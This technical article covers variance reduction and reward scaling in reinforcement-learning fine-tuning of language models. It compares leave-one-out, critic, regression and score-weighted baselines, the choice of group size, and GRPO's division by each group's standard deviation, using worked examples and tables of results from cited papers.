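When the baseline is the mean of all G rewards in the group, each advantage, and therefore the policy gradient, is (G − 1)/G times its leave-one-out value. The factor is 0.5 for two responses and 0.94 for sixteen. If all groups are the same size, the factor has little effect on AdamW's updates, and a higher learning rate can compensate for it. If group sizes differ, prompts with smaller groups get less weight. The factor also matters when the KL penalty is a separate term in the loss, as in GRPO, because the factor shrinks only the reward term. With two responses, this has the same effect as doubling the KL coefficient β. The variant Dr. GRPO drops GRPO's division by the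 group's standard deviation.

With either baseline, the gradient is zero when all rewards in a group are equal. If the model solves a problem 90% of the time, 43% of groups of eight responses contain only correct answers, and generating those groups uses compute without contributing to the gradient.

### How many responses per prompt

Larger groups give a better baseline but leave room for fewer prompts. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, express the trade-off in a formula. With M prompts and G responses to each, the mean squared error of the leave-one-out gradient is

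c₁/M + c₂/(MG) + c₃/(MG(G − 1)).

Here c₁ measures how much the true gradient differs between prompts, c₂ is the sampling noise that would remain even if the trainer knew the policy's mean reward exactly, and c₃ reflects the extra noise from estimating that mean within the group. For a fixed total of N = MG responses, the error is (c₁G + c₂ + c₃/(G − 1))/N, which is smallest at

G* = 1 + √(c₃/c₁).

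If c₃ is 49 times c₁, the best group size is 8. Excluding the c₂ term, which doesn't depend on G, the error is 51c₁/N for groups of 2, 15c₁/N for groups of 8 and 34c₁/N for groups of 32.

Zhou and colleagues concluded that the best group size depends only on the training data and the model architecture, not on the budget or the number of iterations. Gong and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, found that the best size can also change during a run. They therefore estimate c₃/c₁ at steps 0, 25 and 50, then every 50 steps. On mathematics and coding tasks, their adaptive choice beat fixed group sizes. A small c₁ makes the ratio unstable, so their method penalises group sizes whose error it can't estimate well.

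*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* reports an experiment that isolates how using fewer prompts affects gradient noise. Each prompt had a fixed baseline, calculated from eight separate responses, so baseline quality did not depend on how many responses were sampled per prompt to estimate the gradient. For the same total number of responses, sampling eight per prompt gave a noisier gradient than sampling one per prompt. The difference was larger when the prompts came from several domains, as expected if their gradients point in more varied directions.

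### A learned value network

PPO's critic, V(x, y_<t), predicts the final reward from the prompt and the tokens generated so far. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) turns these predictions into an advantage for each token. It starts from the change in prediction at each step,

δ_t = r_t + γV(x, y_≤t) − V(x, y_<t),

and adds up the later changes with shrinking weights:

Â_t = δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

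Here r_t is the reward at token t, which is zero before the last token except for the KL penalty. V is zero after the last token. Ahmadian and colleagues set the discount γ to 1, so the main remaining choice is λ, which lies between 0 and 1.

At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, and the advantage is the final reward minus V(x, y_<t). The critic acts only as a baseline, so its errors add noise but no bias. At lower values of λ, the critic's later predictions partly replace the actual reward. This makes the advantage less noisy, but errors in those predictions bias the gradient.

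For example, suppose an early token decides whether the response will be A or B, and the critic predicts 10.5 throughout because it doesn't yet distinguish between them. If the response is A, its reward of 11 exceeds the prediction by 0.5, and this error appears only at the last token. With λ = 1, the deciding token gets the full advantage of 0.5. With λ = 0, it gets none, so the update doesn't directly reinforce the choice of A. With λ = 0.95 and fifty tokens between the decision and the end, it gets 0.04.

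*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* estimates that a critic roughly doubles memory use and the computation needed for optimisation, and Ahmadian and colleagues count up to four models that PPO must load at once. However, with a critic, the trainer needs only one response per prompt, and the baseline can change over the course of a response.

Ahmadian and colleagues tested whether the variance reduction from a lower λ is worth its bias. They trained PPO with λ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1, using Llama-7B and Anthropic's dialogue dataset. The reward fell steadily as λ fell, so λ = 1, the setting with the least variance reduction, did best. In this test, the bias from replacing real rewards with the critic's predictions outweighed the benefit of lower variance. The researchers suggest that a fine-tuned language model already concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each step, which keeps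 gradient noise manageable. The result doesn't show that baselines are unnecessary, because PPO still subtracts the critic's prediction at λ = 1.

They then compared complete methods on Reddit summaries and on dialogue. GPT-4 judged each model's responses against the original ones in the dataset, giving these win rates in percent:

| Method | Baseline | Summaries (Pythia-6.9B) | Dialogue (Pythia-6.9B) | Dialogue (Llama-7B) |
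|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four responses | mean of the other three | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, two responses | the other response | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE | running average | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | learned, λ = 1 | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | learned | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | none | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

RLOO with four responses beat PPO by 10 to 32 points and DPO by 2 to 11. The largest gap over PPO was on dialogue with Llama, where the PPO run may have gone wrong, since its responses averaged 16.5 tokens against 60.6 for RLOO. RLOO also trains on more responses per prompt, which would help even without a better baseline.

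The running average did at least as well as the learned baseline in all three settings. However, the methods also differed in what counted as an action, which was the whole response with the running average and each token in vanilla policy gradient, which used the learned baseline. For short responses and a single reward model, the learned baseline seems to have added little.

### Predicting the baseline from the model's own states

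*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* introduces POISE, which replaces the critic with a linear regression. The policy's hidden states, the internal activations it computes while processing text, contain information about how likely it is to succeed on a prompt. POISE averages these states over the last tokens of the prompt and of the reasoning, adds statistics on the uncertainty of each token prediction, and predicts the expected reward from both. The model computes these quantities anyway, so POISE adds negligible overhead.

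Predicting a response's baseline from its own features biases the gradient. POISE therefore samples two responses per prompt and predicts each one's baseline from the other's features. On seven mathematics benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 50.1% with this method, compared with 40.7% when each baseline was predicted from the response's own features. PPO with a critic scored 49.3%.

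In a larger test, the researchers trained on 92,000 prompts from six domains, with the same compute budget for each method. POISE averaged 58.1% across 17 benchmarks, compared with 56.4% for RLOO with two responses per prompt and 56.8% for DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with eight. The comparison with RLOO is more informative because RLOO used the same number of responses per prompt as POISE and differed only in the baseline. RLOO's baseline was the reward of the other response, which is a crude estimate of the average when rewards are 0 or 1. POISE's regression gives a smoother estimate by learning from many prompts. An estimate of gradient variance, taken from the optimiser's running averages, was also lower for POISE than for RLOO throughout training.

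### The variance-minimising baseline

The mean reward is a natural baseline, but it isn't generally the one that minimises the variance. For a baseline b, the variance is

E[(r − b)²‖s‖²] − ‖E[r s]‖².

The last term doesn't depend on b. Setting the derivative of the first term to zero gives

b* = E[r‖s‖²] / E[‖s‖²],

an average reward in which each response counts in proportion to its squared score norm. Responses with large scores move the parameters most, so the baseline should be closest to their rewards. Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter also studied this baseline in 2004.

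Weaver and Tao (2013), in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same condition and connect it to Dayan's earlier result for two actions. Dayan's optimal baseline is the mean reward with the two probabilities swapped. In the running example, A's reward is weighted by π(B) and B's by π(A), which gives 11 − p.

In a two-answer example, the policy picks answer A, with reward 11, with probability p, and otherwise picks answer B, with reward 10. At p = 0.5, the mean reward is also the best baseline. At p = 0.9, the mean reward is 10.9 but the best baseline is 10.1, because the best baseline weights each reward by its squared score as well as its probability. B is rarely drawn, but its score is −0.9, against +0.1 for A, so its squared score is 81 times as large. With a baseline of 10.1, either answer gives a gradient estimate of exactly 0.09, which is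 the true gradient.

The table shows the variance after averaging over eight responses to the prompt. The running average is the 3.5 from the earlier example. The greedy baseline requires a ninth response.

| Baseline | Variance at p = 0.5 | Variance at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| Running average of 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.49 |
| Greedy response | 0.0078 | 0.0091 |
| Leave-one-out, four pairs | 0.0156 | 0.0092 |
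| Leave-one-out, one group of eight | 0.0022 | 0.0075 |
| Exact mean reward | 0 | 0.0072 |
| Variance-minimising | 0 | 0 |

Most of the improvement comes from roughly matching the baseline to the prompt's reward level. Weaver and Tao also found that, in tasks with a continuing stream of rewards, the best constant baseline approaches the long-run average reward as the discount factor approaches 1. In their three-state test problem, the best baseline rose from about 0.6 times the average reward at a discount factor of 0.4 to nearly the average at 0.99.

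Computing ‖s‖² exactly for a language model requires a separate backward pass for each token. Li and colleagues avoid this in their Optimal Token Baseline by estimating each token's squared score norm from the output probabilities:

w_t = 1 − 2π(y_t) + Σ_v π(v)²,

where v runs over the vocabulary. The weight is near zero for a token that the model was almost sure to produce and large for an unlikely one. In the two-answer example, this approximation gives exactly the right ratio of 81. Each response's weight at token t is the sum of w up to that point, and the baseline at t is the weighted average reward of the group. The derivation assumes that the gradients of different tokens in a response point in broadly similar directions and that later tokens add about the same total weight to every response.

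When the weighted average is estimated from the group, including a response's own reward shrinks its advantage by a factor that depends on its weight, so responses with large scores lose more. The plain group mean doesn't have this drawback. Li and colleagues consider the bias negligible because it shrinks as the group grows, but it can be large in a small group. In the example at p = 0.9, groups of four give an expected gradient of 0.026 instead of 0.09. The signal-to-noise ratio is 0.71, about the same as leave-one-out's 0.72. Two-thirds of such groups contain only A and give zero gradient under any weighting. The method's benefit must therefore come from longer responses, where weights vary between tokens.

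Li and colleagues tested it on mathematics problems with responses of up to 8,192 tokens and groups of 16. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model answered directly, and a 7-billion-parameter one could run Python code over up to five turns. The table shows each method's highest score during training, in percent. AIME25 is a set of competition problems. The "global" baseline applies one weighted average to the whole response.

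| Baseline | AIME25, direct | MATH500, direct | AIME25, with code | MATH500, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 25.3 | 90.5 | 18.5 | 76.9 |
| RLOO | 24.4 | 90.6 | 20.1 | 76.1 |
| Global weighted baseline | 30.1 | 90.8 | 21.2 | 75.7 |
| Optimal Token Baseline | 30.3 | 93.4 | 28.1 | 84.7 |

The gradient norms help explain the differences. With the competing baselines, the models improved for hundreds of steps before the gradient norm surged and the scores collapsed, whereas the norm stayed level with the Optimal Token Baseline. An earlier write-up, *Variance Reduction for Long-Horizon LLM-RL* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025), shows the same contrast for the model that ran code. The weights themselves seem to matter, because runs that replaced them with response length collapsed early. A collapse can have causes other than gradient variance, though.

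The method also made small groups usable. Groups of four performed about as well as groups of 32 and used 66% fewer tokens for direct answers and 68% fewer with code. With the same number of steps, prompts per step and tokens per response, the saving would have been 87.5%, so the small groups probably needed more steps.

### Does a baseline work by reducing variance?

Some models train well with a constant baseline. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced GRPO's group mean with a constant of 0 or 1, and either constant gave about the same accuracy as the group mean. Rewards were 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the model learned only from correct responses with a baseline of 0 and only from wrong ones with a baseline of 1. They trained on 8 or 1,024 science problems, always using fresh samples from the current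 policy.

The reward scale probably explains much of this result. If the answers in the running example were worth 1 and 0 instead of 11 and 10, omitting the baseline would give a noise scale of 1 at p = 0.5 instead of 441, and a large batch easily averages out noise that small. The experiment shows that training with 0/1 rewards can work despite a poor baseline, but it provides little evidence about reward models whose scores are far from zero.

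In *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, Mei, Chung and colleagues (2023) argue that reducing variance isn't the main benefit of a baseline. They study the natural policy gradient, which here divides each update by the probability of the sampled answer. Its variance grows without limit as the policy approaches certainty, with or without a baseline. Yet they prove that training with the policy's true mean reward as the baseline converges to the best answer, while training without a baseline can settle permanently on a worse one.

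Their explanation is that a baseline makes updates less aggressive. Suppose the policy keeps drawing the same answer. Without a baseline, every positive reward makes that answer more likely, and the probability of the alternatives shrinks exponentially. The policy may then never draw them again. With the mean reward as the baseline, the advantage of the repeated answer approaches zero as its probability approaches 1. The probability of the alternatives then shrinks no faster than 1/t, where t is the number of steps, which is slow enough for the policy to eventually try them.

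In the two-answer example, a natural-gradient learner with a learning rate of 0.1 and no baseline has a 41% chance of never drawing A. One draw of B lowers the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.12, and a second lowers it to 0.04.

The argument has limits. Although both variances are unbounded, the mean-reward baseline still cuts the variance of the natural-gradient update from 913 to 7.3 at p = 0.9. The proofs also assume a separate parameter for each action, one sample per update and a baseline equal to the true mean, whereas language-model training uses shared parameters, large batches and estimated baselines. Convergence can also be slow. In one simulation that started with a probability of 0.88 on the second-best action, the policy took about eight million steps to escape.

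Comparing baselines that give the same variance but differ in aggressiveness could separate the two explanations. At p = 0.5, baselines of 9.5 and 11.5 both give a mean gradient of 0.25 and a variance of 0.25, but each draw raises the probability of the answer drawn with 9.5 and lowers it with 11.5. If variance is what matters, the two should train about equally well, but if aggressiveness matters, the lower baseline should get stuck on B more often. For a language model, the trainer would add an offset to the baseline in one run and subtract one in another, adjust the offsets until the measured variances match, and compare accuracy and the variety of responses. A larger batch wouldn't settle the question, because averaging over more samples weakens both effects.

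The constants 0 and 1 come close to such a test, since a baseline of 0 only raises the probability of sampled responses and a baseline of 1 only lowers it. The two reached similar accuracy, so there is no sign that aggressiveness mattered. But Rahman and colleagues mention earlier work on mathematics by Zhu and colleagues, in which learning only from wrong answers did better, mainly on the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. More varied attempts raise that chance, and less aggressive updates should help with variety.

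### A rule for choosing

For preference training with a reward model, leave-one-out with two to four responses per prompt is a good starting point. The group mean is interchangeable with leave-one-out if all groups have the same size and the KL penalty is part of the reward. If sampling several responses takes too much compute, the alternatives are a critic with λ at or near 1 or, if two responses are feasible, a regression on the model's hidden states. If responses run to thousands of tokens and the gradient norm surges, weighting the baseline by score norm may help. A constant or running average is enough only when rewards are on a common scale across prompts and are close to zero relative to their spread, either already or after the running average is subtracted.

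## Setting the reward scale in policy-gradient training

A baseline fixes the level of the rewards but leaves their scale alone, and in preference training the scale decides how far the policy moves. Multiplying every reward by k turns the KL-regularised objective into

k · E[r] − β · KL = k · (E[r] − (β/k) · KL).

The k in front only rescales the gradient, which a different learning rate can offset, but the k under β changes the optimum. Multiplying all rewards by 10 therefore has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing β by 10, so a value of β is hard to interpret without the reward scale. In the two-answer example, the optimal odds of A over B are e raised to the reward gap divided by β. At β = 0.5, rewards of 11 and 10 give odds of e², or about 7 to 1, while rewards of 110 and 100 give e²⁰, or about 485 million to 1.

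Preference data constrain the scale of rewards, though not their level, because a gap of 1 between two responses' rewards predicts a 73% preference for the higher-scoring one and a gap of 10 predicts 99.995%. But a reward model can be over- or underconfident, and most pipelines rescale its scores anyway. They can do this once the reward model is finished, as rewards arrive during training, across each batch of advantages, or within each prompt's group of responses. Lambert uses "normalisation" for rescaling rewards to between 0 and 1 and "whitening" for giving them a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Many papers call the second operation normalisation too, so "standardising" is a less ambiguous word for it.

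### Centring the reward model

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues standardised the reward model so that its scores had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the starting model's responses to prompts from the dataset. In some experiments they retrained the reward model 19 times while the policy was learning, and standardising kept the scale the same across versions.

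They also found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let β adjust:

β ← β(1 + 0.1e), where e = (KL − target)/target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2.

This controller also corrects for a badly chosen reward scale, but only slowly. β can grow by at most 2% per update, so if the rewards are ten times too large, β needs at least 117 updates to grow tenfold and compensate. According to Lambert, most modern implementations keep β fixed, so the scale has to be right from the start.

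Two later OpenAI papers shifted the rewards without rescaling them. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) set the average score of the human-written reference summaries to 0. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, did the same for demonstrations written by its labellers, on the grounds that adding a constant to every reward does not change the reward model's loss.

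Rafailov and colleagues describe earlier work as giving the rewards a mean of zero on every prompt, but all three of these papers only subtracted one constant across the whole dataset. Suppose again that half of the prompts have answers worth 11 and 10 and the other half have answers worth −3 and −4. Subtracting the overall mean of 3.5 leaves 7.5 and 6.5 on the first kind of prompt and −6.5 and −7.5 on the second, so the critic still has to learn the difference between the two kinds.

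Dividing by the overall spread can do more harm. The standard deviation of those four rewards is 7.0, and nearly all of it comes from the offset between prompts, which preference data don't determine. Dividing by it shrinks the gap between A and B from 1 to 0.14, so at β = 0.5 the optimal odds of A fall from 7.4 to 1.3. The standard deviation within prompts is 0.5 here and doesn't depend on the offsets.

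Centring the final scores doesn't centre the critic's initial predictions. Stiennon and colleagues started the critic from the reward model's weights, which is still common, but a reward model is trained to score only finished responses. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) shows a reward model's outputs at each token of one summary. The score at the final token is 0.65, but most of the earlier outputs lie between −7.0 and −3.9. A critic with those weights would start with predictions several points too low.

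### Rescaling and clipping rewards during training

A trainer can also standardise rewards as they arrive. *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023), a paper on reusing PPO's critic for text generation, describes two versions. In one, the trainer estimates a mean and standard deviation from the initial policy before PPO begins and keeps them constant. In the other, the trainer rescales the per-token rewards in each batch to a standard deviation of 1. Constants change the units of the reward only once, so β keeps the same meaning throughout the run, but its meaning can change if the divisor varies from batch to batch.

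The effect of standardising the reward depends on the order of operations. According to *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025), most open-source PPO code standardises the reward model's score first and subtracts the KL penalty afterwards. In that order, dividing by the standard deviation rescales the reward but not the penalty.

Suppose the standard deviation comes from the current batch, and every response in the batch answers the two-answer prompt. As the policy comes to favour A, the rewards in the batch become more alike, so the standard deviation falls and the standardised gap between A and B grows. The penalty pulls back with a strength of β times the log-odds of A, which grows more slowly. For β = 0.5:

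| π(A) | Raw reward gap | Gap after dividing by the current spread | Pull of the KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 0.88 | 1 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 10.1 | 2.3 |
| 0.999 | 1 | 31.6 | 3.5 |

The policy stops moving when the reward gap equals the pull of the penalty. With raw rewards this happens at π(A) = 0.88. With standardised rewards it never happens when β is below about 1.5, so the policy keeps moving towards certainty. The effect should be milder in practice, because differences between the many prompts in a real batch keep the standard deviation up. Subtracting the penalty from the reward before dividing by the standard deviation avoids the problem.

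The evidence that a running divisor helps comes mainly from simulated robots. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020), scaling the rewards more than doubled PPO's average reward on three movement tasks. A constant factor worked as well as a running estimate, so the benefit probably came from having rewards of a sensible size. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) tested a running divisor on a 7-billion-parameter Chinese-language model and found similar training curves with and without it, possibly because reward-model scores are already of moderate size.

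The same study also standardised the rewards and clipped them:

r̃ = clip((r − r̄)/σ, −δ, δ),

where r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards. Scaling or clipping the rewards or advantages made training more stable than plain PPO. But with δ = 0.3, the warning signs still crept upwards, which suggested that the policy would eventually collapse onto fixed patterns. In a separate comparison of ways to constrain the policy, only a penalty on entropy or on KL divergence kept training stable for long.

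Clipping at δ = 0.3 is severe. If the rewards are normally distributed, 76% of them lie more than 0.3 standard deviations from the mean, and clipping replaces each of these with one of two values. The policy can still learn which responses are above average, but it learns little about which of those are best.

Wider limits protect only partly against outliers. Lambert warns that responses cut off at the length limit can receive unpredictable scores. In a batch with 32 copies of A, 32 copies of B and one truncated response that scores −5, the truncated response raises the standard deviation from 0.5 to 2.0 and shrinks the standardised gap between A and B from 2.0 to 0.5. Clipping happens after the division, so it limits the outlier's own gradient but doesn't restore the gap. Huang and colleagues deal with the cause by having PPO ignore the reward-model score of any response that doesn't finish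 with the end-of-text marker.

### Normalising advantages over a batch

Many trainers standardise the advantages, either instead of the rewards or in addition to them. *REINFORCE++* (2025) can work with one response per prompt. For each token, it takes the reward minus the sum of the KL penalties from that token to the end of the response, then subtracts the batch mean and divides by the batch standard deviation. The reward and the penalty are divided by the same number, so β still sets their relative weight and the division acts like a change of learning rate. With AdamW, this rescaling matters mostly when the policy loss is added to another loss, such as a critic's loss on shared parameters.

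*OpenRLHF* (2024), a widely used training framework, normalises both rewards and advantages. *VinePPO* (2024), a PPO variant for mathematical reasoning, leaves its 0/1 rewards as they are and standardises only the advantages. When a trainer normalises both, rescaling the advantages largely cancels the effect that rescaling the rewards has on step size. But if the trainer applies the penalty between the two rescalings, the first still changes the weight of the reward relative to the penalty.

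The divisor is an estimate. For roughly normal values, a standard deviation computed from n independent samples is typically off by a fraction 1/√(2n), which is 25% for 8 samples and 2% for 1,024. *REINFORCE++* relies on batches of about 1,024 samples, where the mean and standard deviation are nearly constant from batch to batch. The example code in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes the mean and standard deviation over every token in the batch, so long responses influence them more than short ones.

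Batch statistics can't replace a baseline for each prompt. For the two kinds of prompt above, standardising over the batch turns 11, 10, −3 and −4 into 1.07, 0.93, −0.93 and −1.07. Each update then reinforces whichever answer comes up on the first kind of prompt and discourages whichever comes up on the second. If the trainer subtracts each prompt's own mean and then divides by the standard deviation of the centred rewards across the batch, the better answer gets +1 and the worse one −1 on both kinds of prompt.

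*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) justifies standardising rewards over a batch by pointing out that shifting the rewards changes the variance of the gradient. This is a good reason to subtract the mean but not to divide by the standard deviation, since multiplying all rewards by a constant leaves the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio unchanged.

### Dividing by each group's spread

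GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its own group, so the divisor varies between prompts. Suppose a group contains one response A with a reward of 11 and three responses B with a reward of 10 each. The mean is 10.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so A gets an advantage of 1.73 and each B gets −0.58. If A's reward were only 10.01, the standard deviation would be 0.00433 and the advantages would be the same.

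A gap of 0.01 corresponds to a preference of 50.25%, which is almost certainly smaller than the reward model's own error, but GRPO gives it as much weight as a gap of 1, which corresponds to a 73% preference. Implementations add a small constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero, but it is usually far too small to prevent this. With a constant of 0.1, A's advantage would be 1.41 for the gap of 1 and 0.07 for the gap of 0.01.

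When rewards are 0 or 1, the gap between them is never trivial, but the mix of right and wrong answers still sets the size of the advantages. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, give the advantage of a correct response as the square root of the ratio of wrong to correct responses. This is 3.87 when one response in sixteen is correct and 1 when half are. PPO-style clipping doesn't limit the advantage because it acts on probability ratios.

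Wang and colleagues worry that the single correct answer may be a lucky guess. This concern is reasonable for questions with four options, where guessing alone gets 4 out of 16 right on average. It seems less serious for ordinary mathematics. They class 56% of the problems in a common training set as having a limited range of answers, but their estimates imply that a random guess would be right only about 1.5% of the time across the whole set.

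One alternative to GRPO gives every correct answer the same advantage and scales the advantages of wrong answers to balance them. It averaged 36.6% on eight benchmarks with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 34.2% for GRPO. But it also gives more weight to prompts that the model often gets right, and this may explain the gain, rather than ignoring lucky guesses.

### Why GRPO is not equivalent to DPO

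Because GRPO divides by the spread of the group's rewards, how it treats two responses depends on what else the policy sampled. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* uses this to prove that GRPO isn't equivalent to DPO. An objective in DPO's class can weight pairs differently on different prompts, but must weight all pairs on the same prompt equally. One counterexample is enough to show that GRPO breaks this rule.

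The paper's example has four responses with rewards of 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2. The paper rounds their standard deviation to 0.45, so the advantages of the first two responses differ by 0.89. With the more precise value of 0.438, they differ by 0.91. If those two responses formed their own group, their advantages would differ by 2.0.

The two groups in this comparison differ in both size and content. Keeping four responses but changing the last two rewards to 0.5 each isolates the effect of content. The difference between the first two advantages then rises from 0.91 to 1.94. DPO's margin for the pair would be the same in all these cases.

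The paper also lists leave-one-out as group-dependent, but it depends only on group size. The difference between two leave-one-out advantages is always G/(G − 1) times the difference between the rewards, whatever the other responses are. For groups of a fixed size, the dependence on the other responses therefore comes from dividing by the group's standard deviation, not from the baseline. This dependence fades as groups grow, because the group's standard deviation approaches the policy's true standard deviation for the prompt.

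### Which prompts gain weight

The division also changes how much each prompt counts. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) derive this effect for 0/1 rewards in *Don't Let Gains FADE*. If the policy solves a prompt with probability p, the weight on the difference between the average scores of correct and wrong responses is p(1 − p) without the division and √(p(1 − p)) with it. Compared with the undivided gradient, GRPO therefore gives relatively more weight to prompts that the policy nearly always solves or nearly always fails.

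The argument for omitting the division, as Dr. GRPO does, is that this reweighting changes the objective. With large groups, GRPO maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p instead of the average success rate p, because the weight 1/√(p(1 − p)) is the derivative of 2 arcsin √p. Raising a prompt's success rate from 1% to 2% then counts about four times as much as raising it from 50% to 51%.

With small groups, the bias is much weaker than the formula suggests. The table gives the expected weight of a prompt relative to one with p = 0.5:

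| Success probability | No division | Division by the exact spread | Division by the spread of eight responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

When success on a prompt is rare, most groups of eight contain no correct answer and contribute nothing. Dividing by the standard deviation can't change that, and it raises the prompt's relative weight by at most 43%. When a group does contain a correct answer, that answer's advantage is too small for how rare it is. At p = 0.05, its advantage would be 4.36 with the exact mean and standard deviation, but it can't exceed 2.65 in a group of eight. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that, in groups with mixed results, dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove the errors that depend on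 difficulty.

### The division as an adaptive step size

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend dividing by the standard deviation of a prompt's rewards as a way to adapt the step size. Gradient ascent can safely take longer steps where the objective curves less. For 0/1 rewards, they prove that the curvature of a prompt's success rate near the current parameters is at most a constant times this standard deviation. Dividing by it therefore allows a longer step on prompts whose success rate curves less, while keeping the step within the region where the bound holds.

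The proof makes the strong assumptions that each prompt has exactly one correct answer, the policy is log-linear, there is no KL penalty, and the learner knows the exact gradient and standard deviation for one random prompt at a time. It also assumes that training on one prompt has no effect on the others. Under these conditions, Ge and colleagues bound the smallest squared gradient that each method reaches during a run. GRPO's bound is the bound for undivided REINFORCE multiplied by 2.5 times the average standard deviation.

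GRPO therefore has the better guarantee when the average standard deviation is below 0.4, which is the value for a prompt with a success rate of 20% or 80%. This comparison is between two upper bounds, and a small gradient doesn't mean the policy is good.

Some of the assumptions matched real training better than others. Estimated curvature and reward variance had a rank correlation of 0.41 at the same checkpoint and almost none across different checkpoints. Gradients from different prompts were nearly orthogonal at first but became increasingly coupled. In a run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the multiplier fell below 1 early and ended at 0.47.

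The main comparison used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on school mathematics with groups of eight. The division made no difference for the first 100 steps. By step 300, the model trained with it led by about 3 percentage points on easy problems and 7 on hard ones, and the gap then narrowed. At 7 billion parameters, the division helped in one run on harder problems. On a training set the model had largely solved already, three runs per method showed no clear difference.

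Other studies that compared average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks found almost no effect, including Xiao, Zhang and Cao (2025), in *BNPO*:

| Study | Model size | With division (%) | Without division (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 0.5 billion | 34.24 | 34.23 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 1.5 billion | 38.4 | 38.9 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 7 billion | 47.1 | 47.1 |

These figures compare only one checkpoint per method, so some of the disagreement could come from a benefit that appears in the middle of training and then shrinks. Xiao and colleagues also tried a divisor that adapts to the current distribution of success rates. It did slightly better than either option, with 39.5% and 48.0%.

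Ge and colleagues also propose a variant, IS-GRPO, that largely addresses the objection about bias. It samples prompts in proportion to their standard deviation, then divides each prompt's gradient by that standard deviation. The two factors cancel on average, so the expected update has the same direction as it would without the division, but each step is still adapted to its prompt. On the largely solved training set, this variant performed slightly better than the others.

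Decugis and colleagues find that if every prompt carries an equally strong signal, the weight that minimises noise is p(1 − p), which means no division. If hard prompts carry more signal, they should get extra weight. In their programming experiments, the undivided weight suited a 32-billion-parameter model, while a 7-billion-parameter model did better with more emphasis on hard problems. GRPO's division is a crude way to favour hard prompts because it also adds weight to very easy ones.

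### When rewards barely differ

Without the division, a prompt whose responses all receive similar rewards gives almost no gradient. With the policy's mean reward as the baseline, the gradient for a prompt is E[(r − r̄)s], where s is the score. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality bounds its length:

‖∇‖ ≤ σ_r · √(E‖s‖²),

where σ_r is the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's own responses. The bound doesn't involve the average reward, so a poor policy can have a tiny gradient. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, state the same dependence on σ_r for group-based training without the division, and point out that the gradient is exactly zero when all rewards in a group match.

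A small σ_r can have two causes, which need different remedies. One is that the reward model compresses the differences between responses. If it scores A at 10.01 and B at 10, it still ranks them correctly, but the gradient at p = 0.5 falls from 0.25 to 0.0025. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy then gives A a probability of only 0.505. Accuracy on preference pairs wouldn't reveal this, because it depends only on the ranking. If the compression affects all prompts equally, multiplying the rewards or lowering β fixes it.

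The other cause is that the policy rarely produces a different response. Suppose response A has a reward of 11 and response B has a reward of 10, but the policy gives A a probability of 0.001. Only 0.8% of groups of eight then contain an A, and rescaling the rewards cannot create a gradient in the other groups. The trainer has to make A more likely to appear in a group, either by sampling more responses or by first fine-tuning on examples of good answers.

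### What to set and what to log

With a reward model, a trainer can sample several responses per prompt from the reference policy before training, measure the typical standard deviation of rewards within a prompt, and divide all later rewards by that constant. With a β of 0.5, if one response then scores one standard deviation higher than another, the optimal policy's odds of choosing it over the other are e² times the reference policy's. If the code also divides by a number that changes during training, it should subtract the KL penalty from the reward before that division. Subtracting a baseline for each prompt and then dividing the whole batch by one number keeps the relative weight of prompts unchanged.

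GRPO's division by each group's standard deviation is riskier with a reward model than with 0/1 rewards, because it amplifies score differences that may be only error. If the trainer keeps the division, the constant added to the standard deviation should be about as large as that error. Comparing two reward models trained on the same preference pairs with different random seeds gives a rough estimate of the error, after subtracting each model's mean score for each prompt. With 0/1 rewards, leaving out the division is a reasonable default, but the division is worth testing when many of the training problems are still hard for the model.

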